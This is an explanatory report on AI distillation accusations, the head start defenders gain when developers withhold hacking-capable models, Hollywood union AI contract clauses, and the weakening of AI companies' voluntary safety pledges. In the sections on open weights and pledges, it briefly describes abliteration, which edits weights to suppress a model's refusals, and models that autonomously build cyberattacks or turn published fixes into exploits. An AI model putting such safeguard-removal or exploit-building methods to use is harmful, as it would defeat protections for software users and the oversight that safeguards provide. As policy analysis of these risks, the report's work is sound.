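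According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had traced over 16 million exchanges with Claude to more than 24,000 fake accounts used by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September, three US security agencies accused those companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

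China had already rejected a similar White House accusation in April. Its embassy in Washington called that claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

People who accept that distillation happens still disagree about how much it matters. Lambert thinks the focus on it obscures the role of training environments, simulated tasks that a model practises on and a program can mark. By Lambert's account, American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and their followers, many of them Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. If so, signatories would still help outsiders catch up even if they blocked every fraudulent account. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House technology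 adviser, argued that distilled abilities may not last as companies get better at detecting distillation.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest cyberattacks. A developer can't train on answers that closed services refuse to give, so a model that relied heavily on distillation should be weakest on the requests those services refuse most often. But the results would look the same if the developer hadn't trained the model much on hacking.

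### How much time withholding gains

Suppose the leading developers agree not to sell models with a dangerous new skill, and give them only to people who can use them for defence. Outsiders will eventually publish an open model with the same skill. The defenders' head start, H, is

H = L + d + w

where L is the usual lag when outsiders can buy access to the closed model, d is the extra time they need if they can't distil it, and w is any time they choose to wait before publishing. If L is five months, d is two and w is half a month, the defenders have seven and a half months. If they need six months to fix the most important software, they finish in time. If they need a year, attackers have four and a half months in which to use what is still broken.

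Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues report. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It then held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues consider both models strong at building complete attacks on their own. On that view, defenders had about 143 days before the weights of a comparable model were released, including the two weeks that Z.ai held them back.

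Open models may need more than five months to match Mythos Preview in full. Barry's estimate, counted back from GLM-5.3's release, puts that model level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Epoch AI also found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on its hacking index. An open model that follows six months behind the trend would need about 13 months to match it, or until May 2027. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the target.

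The case also does not show how large d is, because Anthropic was the only company holding back. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. In CAISI's tests, with the outer safeguards off, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark and clearly worse on another. Chinese developers could try to distil GPT-5.5, even though they could not distil Mythos Preview. An agreement can gain the extra time only if every developer with a comparable model keeps to it.

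Defenders would have some head start even if signatories withheld nothing. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview with safeguards that never failed, attackers would still have had to wait for a comparable open model. Withholding a model also protects against safeguard failures and may delay open models by preventing distillation. Signatories have to withhold each new model, but defenders can then stay several months ahead for as long as open models lag behind. Once an open model has a skill, signatories gain almost nothing by continuing to withhold it.

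After defenders find flaws, they also have to fix them and get the fixes to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3, with about $1,000 of computing power, could work out attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Published fixes show attackers where to look, so the defenders' head start has to last until the fixes reach people's machines.

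### What still holds outsiders back

The largest open models need far more hardware than most people have. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, nearly 60 times the memory of the RTX 4090 gaming card. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports.

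Different outsiders therefore face different lags. A criminal group or a company can rent the machines and use an open model as soon as it comes out. Someone with a single gaming card has to wait for a smaller model that is equally good. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, includes an August 2025 finding that such a model arrives within a year of a closed model first reaching that level.

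Open models are also weaker at long tasks. Lambert finds that they handle large amounts of text less well and that users have to restart them more often than Claude or OpenAI's Codex. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan. The difference matters because a skilled person could take over the planning but might not be able to make up for the missing hacking skill.

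Outsiders may also stop publishing their best work. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's service, though Alibaba has published many other models. Meta, which released the Llama models for download, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. If more developers do the same, the lag could grow without any agreement. But a newcomer can reverse that, as Amazon did in December with Ergo.

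### Open models as a defence

Open models also help the people whom an agreement is meant to protect. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not just the few organisations that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview. The model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told reporters that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

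SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated. According to The Next Web, he says a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, while a hospital can't. Lambert returned to the subject in October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, with *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He wrote that the risks had begun to materialise, but he saw the strain on responders as a sign that the system was working. Defenders gain most from open models where they can install fixes quickly, but where they can't, a head start based on closed models is more useful.

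### Video models

Open video models also trail closed ones, as Kandinsky Lab concedes, but these measurements cover only language models, so they don't show by how many months. New open video models depend on a few companies, and Alibaba and MiniMax already withhold or restrict theirs. Hardware is less of an obstacle than for the largest language models, since a gaming graphics card can run Kandinsky.

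The calculation about withholding doesn't apply to film work either. Studios mostly use video models that other companies train, so declining to use Synthetics does nothing to slow the development of open models. A producer also only needs a model that is good enough for the scene. An open model may already be good enough for a shopkeeper who appears for two minutes. But a lead role in a 100-minute film would require keeping the same face, voice and manner across 1,200 five-second clips.

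## What do union AI clauses cover, and who is outside them?

A union contract covers even small parts, such as a shopkeeper, on a signatory's production. In 2026, the writers', actors' and directors' unions each negotiated a new four-year contract with the AMPTP that addresses AI. Studios accepted firm duties when they use AI to copy a real performer and looser ones when they use it to invent one. They kept nearly all control over using their old scripts and films to train models.

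### Scripts

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its main AI terms in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months. Under those terms, AI output doesn't count as a writer's work, so a studio can't use an AI-generated first draft to reduce the pay or credit of the person who rewrites it. A studio also can't require writers to use AI, and it has to tell them if material it gives them came from AI. According to the WGA, the 2026 contract keeps all these terms and adds a clause about training.

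Under the Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026), a studio that licenses scripts to a buyer for training an AI system must notify the union in writing and, if the union asks, meet to discuss the deal, including payment, "if any". The union can't block the licence. The duty applies only if the buyer is outside the studio's corporate group, pays for the licence and is training a system that the public can use commercially. A studio that trains a private model on its own scripts doesn't have to notify the union under this clause, though the union can ask about the studio's AI plans at meetings held at least twice a year.

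### Performers, copied and invented

SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas in 2023, after a strike. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 terms mostly address ways around those rules. A studio can now build a replica from a film's footage without scanning the actor, so the contract specifies that the same protections apply. If an actor supplies a ready-made replica, the studio must pay at least the day rate plus residuals, the further payments actors receive when a production is shown again. Previously, the two sides could agree on any price. On films that start shooting in July 2027 or later, a studio will need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub them into another language.

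One rule affects outsiders who buy a replica from a signatory studio. The studio remains responsible for what the buyer does with the replica unless the union accepts the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to follow the same rules, including arbitration. The rule doesn't apply to an outsider who builds a likeness of the same actor from a film clip, because they haven't bought anything from a signatory or agreed to the union's rules. The actor then has to rely on likeness laws.

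Synthetics have no owner who could refuse consent, so the contract relies on the "significant additional value" test instead. The two sides left the phrase undefined, according to TheWrap, but comparing a Synthetic with a replica helps clarify it. A studio might argue that a stunt is too dangerous for any human. Crabtree-Ireland said the union would then ask why a replica of a member couldn't perform it, since replicas and Synthetics can do much the same things and the member would be paid. That leaves few good cases for a Synthetic, perhaps mainly characters who are themselves artificial. A studio could still argue that the money saved on a minor role improves the rest of the film, and an arbitrator would have to decide whether that counts.

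The definition of a Synthetic also excludes generated characters voiced by a person, although the contract would cover the voice actor. It includes only characters in human roles that a person would otherwise have played, so a studio might claim that it would have cut the role rather than hire somebody.

The union's right to seek damages above a performer's pay matters because damages limited to that pay might not deter a studio from breaking the contract. Suppose that hiring an actor to play the shopkeeper costs $1,300, generating the character costs $100, and a studio that ignores the process has an even chance of losing in arbitration. If damages stopped at the actor's pay, the studio would save $1,200 and lose an average of $650. Damages would have to exceed $2,400 to make the breach unprofitable on average.

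For a studio that follows the rules, the main deterrent is the process. A month's wait and a lawyer's time cost far more than the $1,200 saved by replacing one shopkeeper role. But a long-running series that replaced 200 such roles would save $240,000, and if the studio could bargain over all of them at once, the process would cost little more than it does for one. The contract may therefore deter occasional use better than large-scale replacement, which working actors have most reason to fear.

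### The "Tilly tax"

SAG-AFTRA had considered a simpler deterrent, under which a production that used a Synthetic would pay a union fund what a member would have earned in the role. People in the industry called it the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. The British studio Particle6 unveiled Norwood in 2025, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) quotes Crabtree-Ireland as saying that "the economic incentives" should "drive work for humans".

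In the example, the tax would raise the cost of a Synthetic shopkeeper from $100 to $1,400, which is $100 more than hiring the actor. A studio might still want a Synthetic for artistic reasons, but it couldn't save on wages by using one. The unsigned producer would still pay $100, and the signatory would lose its only way of matching that price.

Two studio sources told TheWrap that AMPTP rejected the tax because studios' use of Synthetics was still hypothetical. Studios have long resisted setting terms for a technology before its use is established, and that reluctance contributed to the 2023 strike. Crabtree-Ireland has said that one reason not to ban Synthetics is that AI companies beyond the union's reach could ignore the ban, and studios would have good reason to fear the competition.

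Advertisers had accepted a version of the tax a year earlier. Under the commercials contract, which runs for three years from April 2025, an advertiser who uses a Synthetic alongside at least one human performer must pay the union's benefit funds one and a half session fees, according to the union's summary (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). A session fee is the basic payment for making the commercial. The advertiser also owes benefit contributions on that amount and, where they apply, the usual fees for showing the commercial. A human performer working a single session at the union minimum earns one session fee, so the charge for a Synthetic is 50% higher, not counting the cost of generating it. If no human performer appears on camera, the advertiser and the union bargain over the amount.

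The commercials contract forbids advertisers from using a Synthetic "primarily or materially" to save money on performers. An advertiser who prompts an AI system with a real performer's name or picture to create a Synthetic must get that performer's consent and pay at least one session fee.

### Directors, games and animation

The other contracts cover less ground or follow the same pattern. The directors' union announced that, in its deal, the studios reaffirmed a 2023 promise that a person will continue to do directors' work (DGA, 2026). Directors also gain control over AI-generated footage, and employers will pay for a new training programme.

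Video game performers struck for almost a year before they ratified a contract in July 2025. The contract requires consent and disclosure when a company uses a replica, and it lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* (Smizer and Thomas, 2026) presents these terms as new industry standards. TV animation actors approved two more four-year contracts in October 2026 (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) had listed expanded AI protections among the gains.

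### Training without a licence

The actors' film and television contract has almost the same training clause as the writers' contract. A studio must notify the union if it sells an unaffiliated company the right to train a commercial model on members' performances, and discuss the deal if asked. The commercials contract is stricter, because an advertiser needs the union's consent to use members' work for training or to authorise anyone else to do so.

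All of these clauses apply to a signatory that trains a model or permits someone else to. If a developer copies films from the internet without asking, no signatory has done anything that would trigger a notice, a meeting or a request for consent. The clauses may put a more careful developer at a slight disadvantage, because if it negotiates a licence, the studio has to tell the union, which may ask for a share of the money. A developer that takes the same films without asking avoids the licence fee and any discussion with the union.

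Copyright law remains an option, but the unions depend on the studios to enforce it. A studio normally owns the copyright in a script it commissioned, so the writer can't sue a developer for copying it. The training clauses don't require studios to sue either. In December 2024, the WGA's leaders urged the studios to take AI companies to court, and in June 2025 Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney.

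### Who has not signed

The writers' contract has an attached list of the more than 200 companies that AMPTP represents. They range from Paramount Pictures to small companies such as Burning Oil Productions, LLC. Other producers can apply to become signatories.

One outsider is Particle6, the foreign studio that created the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. When the actors' union condemned Norwood in September 2025, it accused her creators of using "stolen performances". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of 'AI Actors' Like Tilly Norwood* reported that the union could remind only signatory producers of their duty to give notice and bargain. Particle6's founder, Eline van der Velden, answered that Norwood "represents experimentation, not substitution", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025).

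In July 2026, Particle6 announced that it was developing a feature film, *Misaligned*, with Tilly Norwood, the AI actress it created, in the lead. Nobody had cast her in a film before then, according to CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026). The union's contract can't explain why producers who hadn't signed it didn't cast her earlier. They may have feared hostility from actors and audiences, or she may not have been good enough. As her maker, Particle6 didn't need a casting director's approval to give her a part.

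Micro-dramas are a gap in coverage even for signatories. If an AMPTP company starts making them on more than an experimental basis, the union can ask to negotiate proper terms. If the talks fail, the only remedy under the new terms is for the union to publish advice for performers who negotiate on their own. Most companies that already specialise in the format, including Chinese producers of AI-made dramas, are not AMPTP members.

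Individual creators and model developers are even further outside the reach of union AI clauses. A creator can work without a cast, and a developer such as Kandinsky Lab may never make a film. Neither needs what an actors' union offers, so the union can't put pressure on them by withholding it.

### Why the law leaves them out

American labour law produces most of these gaps. The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain over pay and working conditions with the union its own employees have chosen. Someone who makes films alone has no employees, so there is no union to bargain with. A model developer may have thousands, but they are mostly engineers and haven't chosen SAG-AFTRA to represent them. The act generally doesn't apply to a foreign studio that hires people abroad. Some European governments can extend a contract to employers who never signed it, but the US government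 has no general power to do this.

A union might instead try to reach outsiders through the companies that buy from them. If every large streaming service promised never to show a film by an unsigned producer, most producers would have to sign. Section 8(e) of the act, which Congress added in 1959, makes most such promises illegal. It bars a union and an employer from agreeing that the employer will stop dealing with another business or handling its products. Congress made exceptions for the clothing industry and work on building sites, but not for film.

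Courts allow a union to protect the work of the employer's own staff, even if another business suffers. In *National Woodwork Manufacturers Association v. NLRB* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that let carpenters refuse to hang factory-finished doors, because cutting and fitting doors on site was their traditional job. In 1980, in a dispute over dockworkers and shipping containers, the Court set out two conditions for this work-preservation exception. The agreement must aim to preserve work the employees have traditionally done, and the employer who signs it must have the power to give them that work. When the container dispute returned in 1985, the Court added that a union may try to preserve work even after a new technology has made it unnecessary.

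Limits on Synthetics in a studio's own productions seem to meet both conditions, because acting is work the union's members have always done and the studio decides whom to cast. A promise not to buy finished films that contain Synthetics would probably fail, because the buyer had no control over the casting. Films that a studio commissions from an outside producer are harder to classify, and the answer may depend on how much say the studio has over the cast.

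Antitrust law adds another obstacle. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a union loses its usual antitrust exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on their competitors. SAG-AFTRA can ask an unsigned producer to accept the studios' terms on Synthetics if that is the union's own policy, but it can't promise the studios that it will make their competitors accept them.

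### Binding the members instead

SAG-AFTRA can regulate its own members, and its Global Rule One bars them from working for producers who have not signed a union contract. According to the union's *What is Global Rule One?*, the ban applies worldwide in any field where the union has a national contract, and penalties range from a reprimand to expulsion. SAG-AFTRA's *Message About Global Rule One and No Contract/No Work* argues that producers who could hire professional actors without a contract would have no reason to sign one.

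This gives a single actor a lot of leverage. A producer who wants one well-known union member generally has to sign for the whole production, and the contract then covers every other role in it, including a Synthetic shopkeeper. Using the member's replica instead doesn't avoid this, because the union also forbids members to consent to the use of their replicas in non-union work, according to its commercials contract.

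Some members have broken the rule against non-union work. In NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026), an anonymous survey of 1,379 voice actors, 154 SAG-AFTRA members said they had at some point done such work without permission. They make up 11% of all respondents, so the share among union members must be higher if some respondents weren't members. But the question covered whole careers, so the survey can't show how common the practice is now. Employers have also offered members non-union work. During the video game strike, SAG-AFTRA warned members that one of the companies they were striking against was offering them non-union motion-capture jobs.

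Union discipline can't affect a film made entirely with Synthetics, because there are no performers to withdraw. But as long as the producer needs even one union member, the union keeps its leverage no matter how much of the cast is replaced, because that member is enough to bring the production under contract.

### Is it worth staying outside?

A producer who has not signed the union agreement and replaces an actor with AI saves the actor's wage, pays no residuals or benefit contributions, and avoids a month's wait for the union's answer. For a small role in a cheap production, these savings may be most of what the role would have cost.

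A producer who does not sign gives up access to recognisable union actors, who are often the reason a distributor buys a film or an audience notices it. Suppose a producer saves $200,000 by using no performers, but the best offer from a distributor falls from $900,000 to $600,000. The producer is $100,000 worse off. The producer of a micro-drama or an online advertisement for a small business loses much less, because viewers don't expect to see stars in those formats. Unsigned production should therefore be most attractive in the cheap formats that unions already cover least.

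Distributors can also set their own conditions, because section 8(e) restricts agreements with a union, not a company's independent choice of what to buy. In 2025, Netflix published guidance for its production partners that included a principle against using generative AI to replace performers or union-covered work without consent. Producers who hope to make a series for Netflix have to take that into account, even if they have signed nothing with SAG-AFTRA.

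Producers who use AI-generated footage also lose some copyright protection. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for US copyright. The US Copyright Office takes the view that prompts alone generally don't make someone the author of what a model generates, but it does protect a human's script, editing and arrangement. If a person wrote the script for a generated film, a competitor therefore couldn't copy the whole film, but might be able to reuse individual shots. Studios that sign the union contract have the same problem when they use a Synthetic. Protection shrinks as a model generates more of the film, so producers who rely on AI for everything lose the most.

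Audience goodwill is harder to estimate. Emily Blunt and Simu Liu were among the actors who objected to Norwood, but their objections may not reflect viewers' opinions, because actors have jobs to protect. A producer loses no goodwill if viewers neither know nor care how a film was made.

### How the two sides judge the deal

Crabtree-Ireland said the new rules would ensure that Synthetics "remain the exception in our industry instead of the rule", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. In the union's magazine article *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), he added that the negotiators had achieved more than they expected. The AMPTP welcomed "performer protections" along with the pay and pension terms, and called the deal a practical solution that would keep the industry stable. Neither is a neutral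 judge, because both were recommending an agreement they had just made.

The members' vote is weaker evidence of support than the 91.4% approval suggests. Only 19.25% of eligible members voted, so fewer than 18% of eligible members voted for the contract. Ratification was widely expected (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*), so many of the others may have seen no need to vote.

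Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the case-by-case talks let the two sides work out the rules on real projects and make them more concrete in the next contract if necessary. That is a reasonable approach to a technology that changes every few months. But the next contract is not due until 2030, a year later than under the usual three-year term, and until then much depends on how an arbitrator interprets three undefined words.

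In late 2025, an arbitrator ruled that the news organisation Politico had broken the AI terms of its contract with its journalists' union. The contract required 60 days' notice of AI tools that would substantially affect staff members' jobs, and human oversight of any AI used in newsgathering. Politico had published AI-generated live summaries of political events and offered subscribers a tool that wrote reports from its journalism. The union could rely on a fixed notice period and a stated standard, which gave it more to enforce than the phrase "significant additional value" gives an actor. But the ruling applied only to Politico, and a competing website without such a contract could publish the same kind of summaries without notifying anyone.

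## What do AI companies' safety commitments cover, and why do signatories loosen them?

Nobody can take an AI company to an arbitrator for breaking a joint safety pledge, the way Politico's journalists could with their employer. The five best-known pledges since 2023 have no penalties, and most of their duties are a small burden for a large company. The heavy burden is the duty to stop developing a model that has become too dangerous, and by July 2026 four leading developers had weakened or dropped their promises to do so.

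| Pledge | Companies | Models covered | Main duties | Open weights | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by 2024 | Models stronger than the current best | Test before release, protect unreleased weights, label AI-made audio and video, publish reports | No restriction on publishing | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 | Frontier models | Set risk thresholds, publish a safety framework, stop if risks stay too high | No separate rule | None |
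| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | 6 | Frontier models | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Not among the four duties | None; "morally binding" |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 or 10 | Frontier models | Disclose risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate", be able to shut models down | Developers acknowledge that users can remove safeguards | None |
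| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | 6 named contributors, plus others | AI in general | Ten broad principles | Not in the ten headings | None |

### What the texts require

The 2023 pledge has two versions. The seven companies that signed in July promised to test models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. For the eight more that signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* set the threshold at "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

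The word "current" in the pledge is ambiguous. If it refers to the day of signing, the pledge covers nearly every important model since. If the bar rises with each release, a company has to test its new flagship but not a weaker model that it publishes a month later. When a company also sells closed models, its open-weight models are often weaker. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025, for example, were less capable than its best closed models. OpenAI tested them anyway, and fine-tuned them for harmful tasks to see what an attacker could make them do.

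The companies also promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". That promise covers weights being stolen and posted online, but not a company's own decision to publish them.

The Seoul commitments go further. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, signatories promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. Each would set its own threshold for unacceptable risk and publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Companies could withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but they were still expected to share more with governments. Because companies choose their own thresholds, two of them can keep the same promise while accepting very different levels of risk.

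The Joint Commitment, which the White House also calls an accord on "super intelligence", sets out how a company supervises itself. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. None of the layers sets a level of danger at which the company must stop. An auditor can examine a model before its developer publishes the weights, but the controls apply only to models that the company runs, not to downloaded copies.

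The accord had no dates until December. The six companies have now agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal standards are due a month later. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, and they only "aim" to hold the first board committee meetings by the end of January. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

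Only the Paris Call deals directly with open weights. In its text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique that finds the part of a model's internal activity associated with refusing requests and edits the weights to suppress it. They also acknowledge that any response should preserve the benefits of open-weight development. These acknowledgements are weaker than the declaration's preceding paragraph, in which developers "commit" to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down models. The shutdown commitment covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies on other people's computers.

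It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in September. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names companies whose staff contributed, while LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling them signatories. Whether they signed matters little in practice, because the foundation didn't intend the principles as regulation. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that no body checks compliance, and that the principles are mainly useful to critics, who can quote them when a company departs from them. One of the more specific passages would let people appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about their health,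 education or legal rights.

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertises a safety pledge and ignores it. But a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had broken a vague pledge.

### Who is missing

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that took part in all five. Microsoft and Amazon attended the September White House meeting but didn't sign the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google and Meta signed the accord but not the Paris Call. Stanciuc counted ten companies and six countries in Paris, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. The tenth company is Sakana AI, from Japan.

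These absences probably matter less than they seem. Google already has a safety framework and has promised to hire an auditor, so it gains little by staying out of the Paris Call. Several companies that publish model weights signed in Paris, including Mistral, Cohere and Black Forest Labs, as did the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The scarcity of Chinese signatories is a larger gap, because Chinese developers make the best open-weight models. Of the five pledges, only the one from Seoul has a Chinese company among its original signatories or named contributors. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are absent from all five. Staying out saves them little money, since an auditor costs far less than training a model, but it lets them avoid saying in advance what they would consider too dangerous to publish.

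### A signature without a framework

The Chinese company at Seoul was Zhipu AI, which renamed itself Z.ai in 2025. It had promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. When it released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, SaferAI found no framework for the model.

Mistral, another signatory, also fell short. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found published frameworks from twelve companies, but none from Z.ai or Mistral. Western companies had also been slow to keep an earlier promise. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By the following April, three had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

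Missing documentation matters more for an open model like GLM-5.2, because Z.ai couldn't withdraw the weights if it later found a problem. The company was more careful with GLM-5.3. It tested the model's safeguards before publishing the weights, and it co-wrote a risk framework for open-weight models. The Seoul commitments may have contributed to that change, but Z.ai had been ignoring them for more than a year, and the attention to GLM-5.2's hacking capabilities may also have contributed.

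In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, also signed domestic safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious threats, protect data and be open about what their models can and can't do. In January 2025, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, compared these commitments with the ones made in Seoul and found considerable overlap. But the Chinese commitments don't include the central promise from Seoul, which was to name a level of risk at which the companies would stop.

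DeepSeek included a safety evaluation in its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, rating the model's own safety as moderate and finding that an external risk-control system improved it considerably. DeepSeek can run that system on its own service, but someone who downloads R1 gets only the model. In the summer of 2026, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba answered a survey about their safety practices from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks. Their silence doesn't prove that they have broken their safety commitments, since a company can test thoroughly and still ignore a foreign campaign group, but it leaves outsiders with little way of checking.

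### Clauses that let safeguards fall

Outsiders can weaken a signatory's promises without persuading it of anything, because some safety frameworks allow for it in advance.

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

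Google DeepMind's February 2025 version is looser. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and adds that the company's own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This condition applies if other developers fail to adopt similar protocols, even if none of them releases anything dangerous.

From 2024, Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in a footnote. If a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate. Meta didn't need such a clause because its 2025 framework put a model at the highest level of risk only if it would "uniquely enable"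 a catastrophe. A model would no longer meet that condition once a rival had published one that could do the same.

This reasoning is sound for a harm that needs only one supplier, because a closed service protects hardly anyone by refusing what an open model will do. It is weaker for harms that add up. Suppose an open model helps criminals break into 100 companies a year, and a closed model without safeguards would add 5 because it is easier to use. The closed model's developer can call that contribution small, but if six developers reason this way and each adds 5, there are 30 more break-ins a year.

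Open models can also easily meet a condition about rivals "without comparable safeguards", because users can strip out whatever safeguards the models have. If open models trail closed ones by the usual lag, one could meet the condition in most areas of risk within about a year of the first closed model becoming dangerous. GLM-5.3 may already have met it for hacking, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

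### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels and promised not to train or deploy a model at a higher level without the safeguards for that level, and to pause if they weren't ready. Under the original policy, Anthropic could loosen these rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A 2024 footnote widened the exception to cover any rival that passed a threshold without proper safeguards. On 24 February 2026, the third version of the policy removed the unilateral promise to pause.

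Anthropic gave three main reasons for loosening its commitments. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a rule that depended on a clear answer was hard to apply. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in regulating AI, and the laws Anthropic had hoped would bind its rivals hadn't been passed. One company also couldn't achieve some of the safeguards planned for the most dangerous models. For instance, protecting model weights against the most capable foreign intelligence services would probably require help from the US government.

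All three rested on the argument that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also promises to do at least as much for safety as its competitors. It would still delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

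Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had seen an early draft, told *Time* that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with what models could do. He approved of the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm.

A more basic objection is that a promise to pause matters only when a company has something to lose by pausing, and it has the most to lose when rivals are close behind. A company that will pause only when it is ahead has kept the easiest part of the promise. Anthropic can answer that nobody benefits if a careful company falls behind, but that depends on how its rivals respond to the pause. In Gan's three-lab scenario, the other labs slowed down too, though the lab that had made the pledge would still have gained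 by breaking it.

Anthropic still showed some restraint after February. In April it withheld Mythos Preview from commercial release, although no rule required this and the model would have sold well. But withholding a finished model is a smaller sacrifice than pausing development, because the company can still use the model to build the next one.

### The July 2026 index

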